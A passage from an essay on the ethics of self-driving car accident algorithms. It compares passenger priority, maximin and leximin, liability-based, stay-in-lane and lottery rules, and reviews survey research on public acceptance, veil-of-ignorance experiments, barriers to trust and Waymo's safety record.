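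Von Hugo's reasoning was better than the headline. He said that if all you know for sure is that you can prevent one death, that should be your first priority. Software usually has much better information about the people in the car than about someone on the pavement, and it can be sensible to act on the more reliable estimate. This justifies caution about unreliable estimates, but it doesn't justify giving passengers priority when the estimates are equally good, as in the truck example.

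A company may owe special care to the people who pay it to carry them, but that doesn't justify giving them strict priority. A bus company has the same duty, and nobody thinks it entitles the driver to run over pedestrians whenever that makes the passengers slightly safer. A car with strict passenger priority would swerve to remove a 1 per cent chance of death for each passenger, even if swerving still gave the pedestrian an 80 per cent chance of dying.

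Defenders can avoid this result by giving passengers extra weight instead of absolute priority. If a passenger's death counts double, the car no longer swerves to remove a 1 per cent risk. It still swerves for the lone passenger in the truck case, where staying scores 1.2 and swerving scores 1.0. Even a fairly modest preference for the passenger would therefore make the car impose a 0.8 chance of death on a bystander to spare one passenger a 0.6 chance.

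### The person with the worst prospects

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh at Johnstown, proposed a different way to program the car in his 2017 paper *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. It draws on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree on if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Rawls thought they would use *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad.

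Leben's car estimates each person's probability of survival on each path. It finds the lowest probability for each path and takes the path where that number is highest. In the truck case, the person least likely to survive has a 0.4 chance if the car stays and a 0.2 chance if it swerves, so the car stays. Harsanyi and Rawls both start with people who don't know who they will be, but Harsanyi has them average the six positions, while Rawls has them look only at the worst one. Leben's rule is attractive because it never worsens the worst-off person's prospects to improve the total.

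The rule needs a way to settle ties, and Leben has changed his mind about which to use. Suppose a trolley will certainly kill either one person or five. The worst result on either track is a death. Under Leben's earlier procedure, the machine removed all the tied results, found no other difference between the options, and chose at random between killing one and killing five. In his 2019 book he prefers *leximin*, which removes one tied result from each option and then compares again. Removing one death from each side leaves four deaths on one track and none on the other, so the machine kills the one person.

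He made the change because the old procedure ranked payoffs of 1, 2 and 2 for three people equally with payoffs of 1, 1 and 2, although the first distribution is better for one person and worse for nobody. So under leximin the number of people matters, but only among those who are equally badly off.

Keeling has argued against the proposal on several grounds. He doubts that self-interested people would choose by maximin at all. Suppose you prefer arriving quickly ($A$) to arriving slowly ($B$), and either of them to dying on the way ($C$). Most of us would accept some very small risk of death, $\varepsilon$, to arrive sooner:

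$$[(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon C] \succ B$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Maximin rules out this gamble however small $\varepsilon$ is, because its worst outcome is death. Anyone who followed maximin consistently would rarely leave the house. Rawls recommended it for choosing a society's basic institutions, where people can't put reliable odds on where they will end up, but Leben's car needs such odds to choose a path.

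Keeling also thinks that the rule gives the worst-off person too much weight. Suppose one path gives a single person a 0.61 chance of dying, and the other gives each of a hundred people a 0.60 chance. Leben's rule sends the car towards the hundred. On average 60 of them would die, while the other path could kill at most one person. A defender might treat 0.60 and 0.61 as a tie, since no car can estimate risks that finely, and leximin would then spare the hundred. But somebody would have to decide how large a difference still counts as a tie. If differences of up to 0.2 counted, the car in the truck case would swerve.

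Keeling also argues that leximin's answer depends on how certain the outcomes are. If staying were certain to kill all five passengers and swerving were certain to kill only the pedestrian, leximin would have the car swerve. If staying instead had a 0.6 chance of killing the passengers and swerving a 0.8 chance of killing the pedestrian, leximin would have it stay. Keeling suspects that Leben has stretched Rawls's idea of a *primary good*, something people want whatever else they want. Survival is clearly such a good, but a probability of survival may not be.

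These objections count against giving the worst-off person absolute priority, but a rule could still give extra weight to people at high risk. Even that rule would have trouble with the helmet case. The rider without a helmet faces the higher risk, so the car would again hit the careful rider who wears one.

### The people who created the danger

None of the rules so far takes account of how people came to be in danger. Kauppinen thinks this is a serious omission, and illustrates it with a case he calls Reckless. Three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work after lunch. Minimising deaths would mean hitting him. Kauppinen thinks that would be wrong, because the students' recklessness is the only reason anyone has to be hit.

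In Kauppinen's terms, the students are *liable* to the harm because they have lost the right not to suffer it through their own conduct. They can be liable without deserving it. People become liable when they had a reasonable alternative but voluntarily did something that they could have known might force someone to choose who is harmed. Other things being equal, whoever controls the vehicle must then shift the risk from people who aren't liable to people who are. Kauppinen's best argument for this is that it is fair, since the students could have avoided the danger by walking home and the man on the footpath had no comparable choice.

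A companion case, Lost Runners, shows the difficulty for cars. Three marathon runners follow a misleading sign, jump a barrier and land in front of a car, reasonably believing that the road is closed to traffic. They aren't liable, so Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one pedestrian to save the three. The two cases would look almost the same to a car's sensors. Software would need to work out what the runners had reason to believe, and Kauppinen accepts that cars won't be able to do this in the near future.

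He suggests that human drivers might take over in places crowded with people, even if the total number of accidents went up. This suggestion was more natural when self-driving cars still struggled with traffic lights than it is now that driverless taxis work in busy cities. He may also overrate human drivers. In his stories they realise at once who is drunk and who is lost, but a driver with a second or two to react will rarely work out whose fault the emergency is.

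Perhaps cars should not judge people even if they could do so accurately. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm 2023) describes the philosopher John Harris's objection to cars that "target" some people rather than others. Harris sees this as a step towards letting machines punish people and condemn them to death. Kauppinen can answer that liability isn't punishment, but the students would still die because of a machine's finding about their conduct, without a hearing or an appeal.

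Part of Kauppinen's view requires no mind-reading, because it concerns the car's own user. Jerry keeps his self-driving car in perfect order, but a freak event sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or steer into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen argues that the car should by default direct the danger towards Jerry, because he chose to travel in a machine he knew might endanger others, while Janey took no such risk. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin hold that a user like Jerry did nothing different from other users and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this clears Jerry of blame but doesn't make it fair for Janey to bear the harm from his trip. Because Jerry's liability is slight, Kauppinen suggests a lottery, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's.

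If we apply the same odds to the truck case, the pedestrian's chance of dying is 0.16 and each passenger's is 0.5. This is hard on the passengers, since the truck driver created most of the danger and neither manoeuvre shifts much of it to the driver. It is harder still on a child whose parents put her in the car. She isn't liable, because she didn't choose the trip, but she will share whatever happens to the other passengers. Liability also gives no reason to spare the motorcyclist with a helmet over the one without. The rider without a helmet made himself easier to kill, but he did nothing to cause the crash.

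### Staying in lane

Lawlor describes a case in which a motorcyclist carrying a passenger jumps a red light in front of a self-driving car that has a green light. The car can brake and hit the motorbike, or swerve and hit a cyclist in the cycle lane. The rider is to blame for the danger, but her passenger isn't, so blame alone doesn't settle whom to spare. Lawlor asks instead who is responsible for preventing each harm. The rider must keep her passenger out of danger, and the car must keep out of an occupied cycle lane. The car should therefore brake and stay on course.

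His general rule is that a car shouldn't swerve to avoid someone in its path if doing so puts anyone else at more than a negligible risk. He considers people to be in a "safe space" unless they are somewhere they shouldn't be. This includes people on pavements and traffic islands, as well as the car's own passengers. If five pedestrians suddenly run in front of a car on a mountain road, the car shouldn't drive over the cliff to save them, because its passenger has done nothing wrong by sitting in it.

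A safe space limits what a car may do, but doesn't require the car to protect everyone in that space. In another of Lawlor's cases, a stray vehicle is heading for two people on the pavement, and a self-driving car could save them by blocking the vehicle's path. He thinks the car shouldn't, because that would endanger its passenger.

The rule is more practical than its competitors because software can apply it by checking whether there is room to swerve without endangering anyone, without comparing people's chances of survival. It also stops careless people from redirecting danger onto careful ones. If cars swerved to save the larger number, a group that ran into the road could get a bystander killed simply because the group had more people. Hard braking can endanger people too, but Lawlor answers that the drivers behind have a duty to leave enough room for a sudden stop.

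In the truck case the car stays in lane, so the expected deaths are 3.0 instead of 1.3. Many people could accept that when the pedestrian's risk is 0.8, even if they reject Lawlor's earlier verdict that a 1 per cent risk is enough to forbid swerving. The rule gets much harder to accept as the numbers rise. Lin, in *Autonomes Fahren*, imagines a car that will kill 10 or 100 pedestrians if it continues forward and one if it swerves. Lawlor's exception for negligible risks doesn't apply here, since the one person would certainly die. He could add an exception for very large numbers, but then he would have to say how many lives are enough to justify swerving.

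The case of Jerry and Janey is also awkward for him. Both have every right to be where they are, and the car is already leaving the road. If it held its course, it would drive into a park and kill someone there, which is what the idea of safe spaces was meant to prevent.

### Leaving it to chance

A car could also toss a coin to decide whether to swerve. In the truck case, this would give the pedestrian a 0.4 chance of dying and each passenger a 0.35 chance. The highest risk anyone faces would be lower than if the car always stayed or always swerved, so someone who cares most about the worst-off person's prospects has a reason to prefer the coin to both. Swerving about 46 per cent of the time would lower the highest risk further, giving all six people roughly a 0.37 chance of dying. But this lottery would result in about 2.2 expected deaths, compared with 1.3 if the car always swerved. Leben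 uses chance only when the options are still tied at the end.

The usual argument for a lottery is that it treats everyone's claim to be spared as equal and singles nobody out. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) add in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* that machines are well suited to running one. People are bad at choosing randomly and may cheat when they toss a coin, but software can make a random choice instantly, and outsiders can check the code afterwards.

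Bodenschatz and colleagues tested whether people want a lottery to decide who is harmed. In a German laboratory experiment, students earned an average of €8.70 on a tedious task. Some then had to choose between cancelling one other person's earnings, cancelling two others' earnings, or letting a computer pick between those options with equal odds. When real money was at stake, 48 per cent of the 50 deciders cancelled one person's pay and 46 per cent chose the lottery. When the choice was hypothetical, 35 per cent of 52 people chose the lottery. Bodenschatz and colleagues take this as a sign that real consequences make a lottery more appealing, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

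Students might have picked the lottery merely to avoid deciding, so the researchers asked 72 others to rate how moral each choice was. Half gave their highest rating to the person who used the lottery, and 46 per cent gave it to the person who cancelled one payment. So at least some people see chance as the right answer and not just a way to avoid deciding.

The researchers then asked 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that must kill either one pedestrian or two on the opposite pavement. About 68 per cent wanted it to kill the one, while a substantial minority, 31 per cent, wanted a random choice. But this case favours a random choice, since only one extra life is at stake. Bodenschatz and colleagues expect people to be less willing to randomise when the difference in numbers is larger.

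The number of people at risk should surely matter, because a coin toss between one person and Lin's hundred would kill the hundred half the time. Lin also objects to tossing a coin when the numbers are equal, because it means choosing between lives without deliberating, when there may be reasons, however distasteful, to prefer one path.

The business ethicist Tobey Scharding looks for a middle way in *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021). Scharding argues that killing a smaller group because of the numbers alone disrespects its members' humanity, and proposes an algorithm that takes account of each person's interests and will probably kill fewer people as a result. A weighted lottery works this way. The car picks one of the people at random and does what is best for that person. In the truck case, it would swerve five times out of six, for about 1.6 expected deaths, and the pedestrian would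 have a one-in-six chance of being spared.

With a hundred people on one side and one on the other, such a lottery would nearly always save the hundred. Very occasionally it would let them all die, so that the one person had a real chance of being saved. Whether this respects that person or wastes lives depends on whether people have a claim to a chance of rescue or only to equal consideration when someone chooses the rule. Harsanyi's argument supports only the claim to equal consideration, and it is hard to see why the hundred should accept less safety to give the one person a chance.

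### Counting people and ranking them

Arguments about these rules often fail to separate whether the number of people should count from whether their personal traits should count. A car can be programmed to kill one person rather than five without using any information about their traits. In Lin's choice between the girl and the grandmother, the numbers are equal, so only age could decide it. One can consistently want cars to count lives and still oppose ranking them by personal traits, and Germany's ban on weighing those traits is not by itself a reason to ignore numbers.

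Leben excludes occupation, race, religion and sexual orientation from his algorithm because using them would produce discrimination. He lets it use age and body size, where the car can estimate them, because they affect whether someone will survive a collision. Using age this way does not value an old person's life less, and it can work in their favour. The pedestrian in the truck case is elderly, and we have given him a 0.8 chance of dying. A younger, sturdier person in the same place might have a 0.5 chance. The highest risk from swerving would then be lower than the 0.6 from staying, so Leben's car would swerve into the younger pedestrian, although it would spare the older one.

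A rule that counts years of life instead of lives puts older people at a disadvantage. People who agree on minimising harm can disagree about which to count. Bodenschatz and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital case in which an algorithm can send a specialist either to a 50-year-old with a 75 per cent chance of survival or to a 59-year-old with an 85 per cent chance. Of 372 Americans, 17 per cent chose the younger patient, 32 per cent chose the one more likely to live, and 51 per cent preferred a random draw.

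A rule that forbids cars to consider age must also specify whether they may consider frailty, which age helps to predict. If the rule excludes frailty because people can't control it, the same reasoning doesn't cover helmets, which people choose to wear. Protecting motorcyclists who wear helmets would therefore require a separate rule.

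## What people approve of and what they would buy

A carmaker that chose one of these rules would still have to sell the car. Many people may think a car should sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians, yet refuse to be that passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) looks for this conflict in six surveys and draws a warning about regulation from the results.

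### The six surveys

The researchers ran the surveys online between June and November 2015. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, gives the total number of participants as 1,928. They were Americans who used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, so they don't necessarily represent the American public. Each was paid 25 cents. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong.

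In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They then rated cars' behaviour on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median rating was 85 for how cars should behave, but only 70 for how people expected manufacturers to make them behave in practice.

The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval was strong once the sacrifice saved five or more. The low figure doesn't count against harm minimisation, because in that case one person dies whichever path the car takes.

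In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. They approved less of sacrificing the passengers when they imagined a relative in the car, but their average approval stayed above the midpoint of the scale (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 66). They also rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would minimise harm by sacrificing them and their relative.

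In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, rating how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for likelihood of purchase. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, report that participants could choose between minimising deaths, protecting the passenger and picking at random. The purchase score is therefore weaker evidence of reluctance than it looks. An even split would give each option about 33 points, so the typical participant may have had no preference for or against the harm-minimising car.

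The last two surveys were about the law. In the fifth, 376 people considered a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the car's occupant to save one or ten pedestrians. They found the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human or an algorithm made it, but were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms. Even when an algorithm would save ten people, average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth, 393 people imagined riding alone, with a relative or with their own child. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties and 59 if it did not.

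### How a rule that saves lives could cost lives

Bonnefon and his co-authors call this conflict a *social dilemma*: everyone would be better off if all followed a policy, but each person gains by defecting from it. They compare it to childhood vaccination, where some parents refuse a vaccine because they perceive a risk to their own child, and so increase the risk to others. If companies sold both kinds of car, few people would ride in the harm-minimising kind, although they would like others to. A government could require it, and the game-theoretic case for compulsion starts from the same conflict. But a requirement might put people off self-driving cars altogether, and the extra deaths in ordinary crashes could then outnumber the lives the rule saved.

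The surveys support some of these steps better than others, and each depends on a further fact about people or traffic.

| Step in the argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| People approve of harm-minimising cars for others | Their judgements about certain deaths carry over to uncertain risks |
| They would buy protective cars for themselves | Stated intentions predict purchases, and buyers know which rule a car follows |
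| They oppose a mandate | Their opposition would survive the passing of a law |
| A mandate would delay adoption | Buyers would give up the cars' other benefits to avoid the rule |
| The delay would cost more lives than the rule saved | Self-driving cars prevent far more deaths than the choice of rule affects |

Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios left out uncertainty. They also warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects public feeling at the beginning of a new issue and may not last. There is some reason to expect a law to change it. Bert Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, describes a driverless car that swerves around a falling tree towards two cyclists and can spare them only by crashing hard with its passenger inside. His study offers evidence that people's moral judgement of such a sacrifice depends partly on what the law says about it. People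 who answered in 2015, when they knew of no such law, might therefore judge the car differently after a legislature passed one.

Whether a mandate for self-driving cars to minimise harm would save lives overall depends on how many deaths it would prevent and how long it would delay adoption, which opinion surveys can't determine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-driving cars would prevent 20,000 deaths a year once they were common, or about 55 a day, and that the mandate would prevent another 20 a year. Over 50 years, the mandate would save 1,000 lives, but delaying adoption by just 18 days would cancel that gain. If the mandate saved 2,000 lives a year instead, it would take a five-year delay to cancel the gain.

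So the argument is strongest if dilemma cases are rare. But then a well-informed buyer has little reason to care how the car would handle one, and the mandate shouldn't cause much delay. It would cause a long delay only if people cared about the rule far more than its effect on their safety justifies. Bonnefon and his co-authors expect that they will, because these situations are so emotionally striking that they may get "disproportionate weight" in private and public decisions.

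The psychologist Kurt Gray told Science News that accidents would fall even if every driverless car protected its passengers, because such cars won't speed, drive drunk or text at the wheel. If he is right, whether people adopt the cars matters much more than which rule the cars follow. A government could then accept protective cars with little loss of safety, although that loss would fall mostly on people outside the car.

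### Greene's demand for precise values

Joshua Greene, whose trapdoor experiment appeared earlier, wrote a commentary on the surveys for the same issue of *Science*. In a passage quoted in *Trolley problem, again* (The Panda's Thumb, 2016), he predicts that carmakers will be criticised whatever they do, either for being willing to kill their own passengers if their cars minimise harm, or for devaluing other lives if their cars protect passengers. This problem goes beyond the concern about sales raised by the surveys, because a government that owned every car and had nothing to sell would face the same complaints.

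Greene traces the problem to our own values, which he says we must make "clear and consistent" before we can put them into machines. Politicians and philosophers can get by with vague abstractions, but software engineers need theories, or criteria for training a machine, that are precise enough to settle which rights people have, what virtue requires and which trade-offs are just. Because he includes rights and virtue, he doesn't assume that the answer will be utilitarian.

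The people in the surveys may not have been inconsistent, however. You can want everyone to pay higher taxes without volunteering to pay extra, and you can want all cars to minimise harm without wanting to own the only one that does. The opposition to regulation is harder to explain this way, since a law would bind everybody. But many people admire those who give a kidney to a stranger and would be horrified by a law requiring it. Those who praised the sacrifice but rejected the mandate may have held a similar view about cars.

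Greene's point about precision seems stronger, because people who agree on a verdict can disagree about the rule behind it. In *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study of experts on self-driving vehicles, 17 participants appealed to the number of lives saved. Some of them also favoured hitting one person instead of a group for the practical reason that a group's movements are harder to predict. If the group were standing still and the one person were running about, that reason would favour hitting the group, so a programmer who had only the experts' shared verdict wouldn't know what the car should do in that case.

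In The Hastings Center's *Driverless Cars*, the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the center, replied that philosophers can't deliver such exactness. He expected drivers, manufacturers, insurers and regulators to muddle through, each pursuing their own interests, and to reach sensible agreements democratically, without any moral algorithm. This is a plausible political forecast, but those agreements still have to be implemented in software, and the car will take one path or the other even if nobody can state the principle behind it.

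Consistency alone is also not enough, because a car that always protected its passengers would be consistent. We would still need a way to choose among consistent sets of values, and Greene later helped test one possible method.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* compared people who took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and found that the perspective strongly determined what they wanted the car to do in a crash. One way to remove this bias is the "veil of ignorance" that Harsanyi and Rawls used, where people choose a rule without knowing which of the affected people they are.

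Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned this device into an experiment in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. In the car version, a car carrying one passenger is heading towards nine pedestrians, and participants imagine that they have an equal chance of being any of the ten people. They have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law requires the car to swerve, and a 9 in 10 chance if it requires the car to stay on its path. The researchers told participants to answer purely out of self-interest, so almost any sensible person would choose the swerve.

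Participants then answered the policy question about cars in the ordinary way, and those who had first reasoned behind the veil chose to minimise harm more often. The same happened with a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. The researchers found that the effect depended on impartial thinking. They ruled out three other explanations: anchoring (sticking close to whatever came to mind first), a general habit of thinking in probabilities, and ordinary perspective-taking.

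Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their results support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their outcomes, but they consider it more important that the veil can help people with real moral problems. The practical claim is better founded than the theoretical one. By giving people equal odds and telling them to be selfish, the experimenters had already chosen Harsanyi's version of the veil, in which saving the larger group is the best bet. Rawls would have withheld the odds. The experiment shows that people will carry an impartial choice over into a later judgement, but someone who believes in strict duties to bystanders can accept that result without changing their mind.

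Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the odds in this experiment are uneven and that its instructions produce the selfishness it measures. The objection about odds seems mistaken, because someone with an equal chance of being each *person* is always more likely to be in the larger group, and Harsanyi's argument relies on this. Their own experiments are more useful. They suspected that people in the 2016 surveys had rejected harm-minimising cars because they considered only the passenger's perspective and forgot that car buyers are sometimes pedestrians too.

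In one experiment, 300 people each divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and one that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Participants who imagined themselves as the passenger put about £20,000 into the self-sacrificing car and £30,000 into the protective one. Others, who read that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians, put about £40,000 into the self-sacrificing car. A second experiment with another 300 people had much the same result. In a third, people who imagined riding with a relative judged the protective car more moral when they saw only the passenger's side, but judged the self-sacrificing car more moral when the scenario included both roles.

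These effects are large, and Martin and colleagues conclude that considering both the passenger's and the pedestrian's perspectives eliminates the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy. However, they describe the odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian as 50/50, which would make self-interest irrelevant, when the scenario only tells participants that they could be either. Anyone who noticed that ten of the eleven people were pedestrians had a selfish reason to prefer the swerve.

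The more serious problem is that car buyers aren't behind a veil of ignorance. You will nearly always be inside your own car when it crashes, and when you are on foot, the danger comes from other people's cars. Remembering that you are sometimes a pedestrian gives you a reason to want a rule for all cars, but hardly any reason to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers. The results are better evidence of how people might vote on a mandate after thinking it over than of what they would buy.

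Adding a third option changes the results again. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) asked 239 Italians to choose between three manoeuvres for a car with one passenger and three pedestrians in its way. The table below gives each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, with expected survivors added in the last column.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Expected survivors |
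|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 2.00 |
| Minimise deaths | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 2.98 |
| Help the worst-off | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 2.08 |

When participants saw the percentages without knowing which belonged to the passenger, 64 per cent chose to minimise deaths and 33 per cent to help the worst-off person. When they saw the labels but did not yet know their own role, the figures were 52 and 42 per cent. After the researchers assigned roles, 72 per cent of the pedestrians chose to minimise deaths. Among the passengers, 28 per cent chose to minimise deaths, 28 per cent to protect themselves and 44 per cent to help the worst-off person.

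Bruno and colleagues describe the worst-off option as only just below the harm-minimising one in expected value, but by their own percentages it saves an average of 0.9 fewer people out of four, and only slightly more than protecting the passenger does. Many participants chose it anyway, which suggests that Leben's maximin rule has some popular appeal, at least when the alternative leaves somebody with a 1 per cent chance of survival. However, everyone saw the scenarios in the same order, and the researchers suspect that this affected the answers.

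At the end, the participants rated cars that followed each rule, and on the whole they found the harm-minimising car both more moral and more appealing to buy than the protective one. This is the opposite of the 2016 result on buying. The Italian participants had just considered the crash from several positions, which most car buyers won't have done. Still, the reluctance that Bonnefon and his co-authors found seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

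### Shariff's roadblocks

In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who had also conducted the original surveys, widened their argument from accident algorithms to trust in general. They cited an American Automobile Association poll in which 78 per cent of Americans said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car and only 19 per cent said they would trust one. They thought psychology might by then be a bigger obstacle than technology, and described three causes of distrust with a remedy for each.

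The social dilemma itself is one obstacle to adoption. In an interview for UCI School of Social Ecology's *The moral thicket slowing adoption of driverless cars* (2017), Shariff said that buyers are understandably reluctant to buy a product that might harm them on purpose, and that "nothing on the market has done that before". He and his co-authors suggest telling people about their absolute risk. As an illustration, if riding in an ordinary car carries a yearly risk of death of 100 in a million, a protective self-driving car might reduce it to 20 and a harm-minimising one to 21, so both would be much safer than the ordinary car.

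This is good advice for persuading people to give up ordinary cars, and it addresses the worry that a mandate would delay adoption. It doesn't resolve the social dilemma, because a buyer who can choose between 20 and 21 will still choose 20. That may be why the paper also recommends appealing to buyers' wish to look virtuous. Its example is the Toyota Prius, a hybrid whose distinctive shape let owners show that they cared about the environment. The idea is less useful for driverless taxis, whose passengers don't own the car and ride in it only briefly.

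The second obstacle is overreaction to accidents. When a driver died in May 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, every major American news organisation covered it, although about 40,200 people died on American roads that year. People judge a risk as higher when examples come to mind easily or arouse strong feelings. They also lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes a comparable mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Shariff and his co-authors feared that frightened consumers, restrictive laws and large jury awards could slow or stall adoption.

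"Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles" advises companies to prepare the public for accidents and to present the cars as improving, never as perfect. It also suggests that politicians consider "fear placebos", which are visible, inexpensive gestures that calm people without reducing the cars' benefits. These proposals conflict somewhat, because being frank about the cars' limitations invites people to judge the evidence, while a placebo works best on people who don't look at it closely. If the public found out that a safety measure was only for show, they might reasonably trust the real ones less.

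The third obstacle is that people can't see how the car makes decisions. Passengers notice its rare failures but not the many small things it does well. Shariff and colleagues don't recommend full transparency, partly because with machine learning even programmers may be unable to explain a decision, and partly because too much explanation makes passengers anxious. They want researchers to find out what information helps people, including pedestrians and other drivers, predict what the car will do. Pedestrians and drivers now rely on gestures and guesses about what a human driver is thinking. For an accident algorithm, the useful information might be a short statement, such as "The car brakes and stays in its lane unless the next lane is clear." Lawlor's rule would be much easier to explain this way than a cost function with dozens of weights.

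### How safe people want the cars to be

*How safe is safe enough?*, published by Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan in 2021, examines the psychological mechanisms behind "extreme safety demands" for self-driving cars. Bruno and colleagues list these demands among the barriers to adoption, alongside low trust and the conflict over accident algorithms. Overconfidence is probably part of the explanation. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan noted in 2017 that people who overrate their own performance resist better algorithms, and that drivers are notorious for overrating theirs.

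Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon who studies trust in autonomous systems, observes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, and that they compare a self-driving car with this flattering picture of themselves. Drivers who believe they crash half as often as average will see a car that crashes 30 per cent less often than average as less safe than their own driving. If everyone believes this, everyone will turn down a car that would prevent almost a third of all crashes.

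Some of these drivers are right. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver can reasonably want a car that drives better than average before letting it take over. A pedestrian doesn't have this reason, because the drivers who pass are a mix of good and bad. People might therefore accept less safe cars if researchers asked which cars they wanted on their street instead of which car they would ride in. Their answers about sacrificing passengers differed in a similar way.

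### What has happened with driverless taxis

Forecasters in 2016 and 2017 imagined private buyers, but most people who have used a driverless car have hired one. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars have had 94 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads, over more than 220 million miles. Pedestrian injuries were down by 93 per cent, crashes with cyclists by 84 per cent and crashes at intersections by 96 per cent. These are the company's figures, and Slotkin says that analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions.

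Figures like these support the claim that delaying the cars would cost lives. They also fit Gray's prediction, since people outside the car have benefited greatly without any public agreement on a rule for dilemmas. They don't show how the cars distribute the remaining harm. Cyclists have benefited less than pedestrians, though they haven't become worse off, which Goodall feared might happen. If human drivers had caused 100 crashes with each group, the cars would have about 16 with cyclists and 7 with pedestrians, raising cyclists' share of the victims from half to about 70 per cent. Cyclists may be harder to predict, and nothing in the figures suggests that an accident algorithm is responsible for the difference.

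The forecast about overreaction has held up fairly well. On a Saturday night shortly before Christmas 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but some also sent confirmation requests to the company's remote staff. The staff couldn't keep up, so cars sat at dark intersections while human drivers went around them. Videos spread, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo later reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections that night. Slotkin adds that none of them crashed and nobody was hurt, while about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day.

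Slotkin may be too lenient with the company here. Dozens of stationary cars could block an ambulance, and people can reasonably want to know how a fleet will behave in a citywide emergency. Still, he is probably right that strong safety figures haven't yet increased public trust much, which he sees as the industry's biggest problem with adoption.

But low trust has not stalled driverless taxis the way Shariff and his co-authors feared. Waymo has kept opening in new cities. A taxi company can grow while the public is nervous, because it needs only some of the people in a city to be willing to ride. Private sales might need broader trust, and the taxis might have spread faster if people had trusted them more.

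There is little sign that accident algorithms have affected adoption either way. Someone who hires a taxi chooses a destination and accepts a price, but doesn't choose how the car would distribute harm in a crash. The 2016 warning was about what buyers would do if they knew that a car might sacrifice them, and people now riding in driverless taxis haven't faced that choice. Their willingness to ride shows that customers will accept a car without first settling how it should distribute harm, but not that they would accept one if the company announced that it would sometimes kill its passengers to save others.

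### Does talking about dilemmas create distrust?

Some people argue that this research helps cause the fear it measures. Dilemma cases are rare, they say, but anyone who has just read about a car choosing to kill its passenger can easily picture it and will therefore think it likely. Shariff and his co-authors describe the same mechanism when they discuss news of accidents. By 2017, they had also collected over 30 million decisions from more than 3 million people through the Moral Machine, their website of illustrated crash dilemmas. If vivid examples do raise distrust, their research has supplied many of those examples.

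The surveys give some support to the objection. In the third one, participants rated their interest in buying a car after imagining that it might kill a member of their family, and even the protective car got a median of only 50. Perhaps they would have been just as doubtful about any self-driving car in 2015. An experiment could test this by showing one group the cars' ordinary safety record and another group the same record with a dilemma added, then asking both whether they would ride. A large difference seems possible, since changing a few lines of text in the experiments with the £50,000 budget moved about £20,000 from one car to the other.

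Even if the objection is correct, it doesn't follow that companies should keep quiet. The 2016 headlines about Mercedes came from one manager's remark, and they would surely have been worse if the public had learned of such a rule from a fatal crash. Callahan asked companies to disclose their failures without delay after a US federal agency, rather than Tesla, announced the Autopilot death more than a month after it happened. A company could be just as open about its accident algorithm, and publish it along with how many miles its cars had driven and how often the rule had made a difference.

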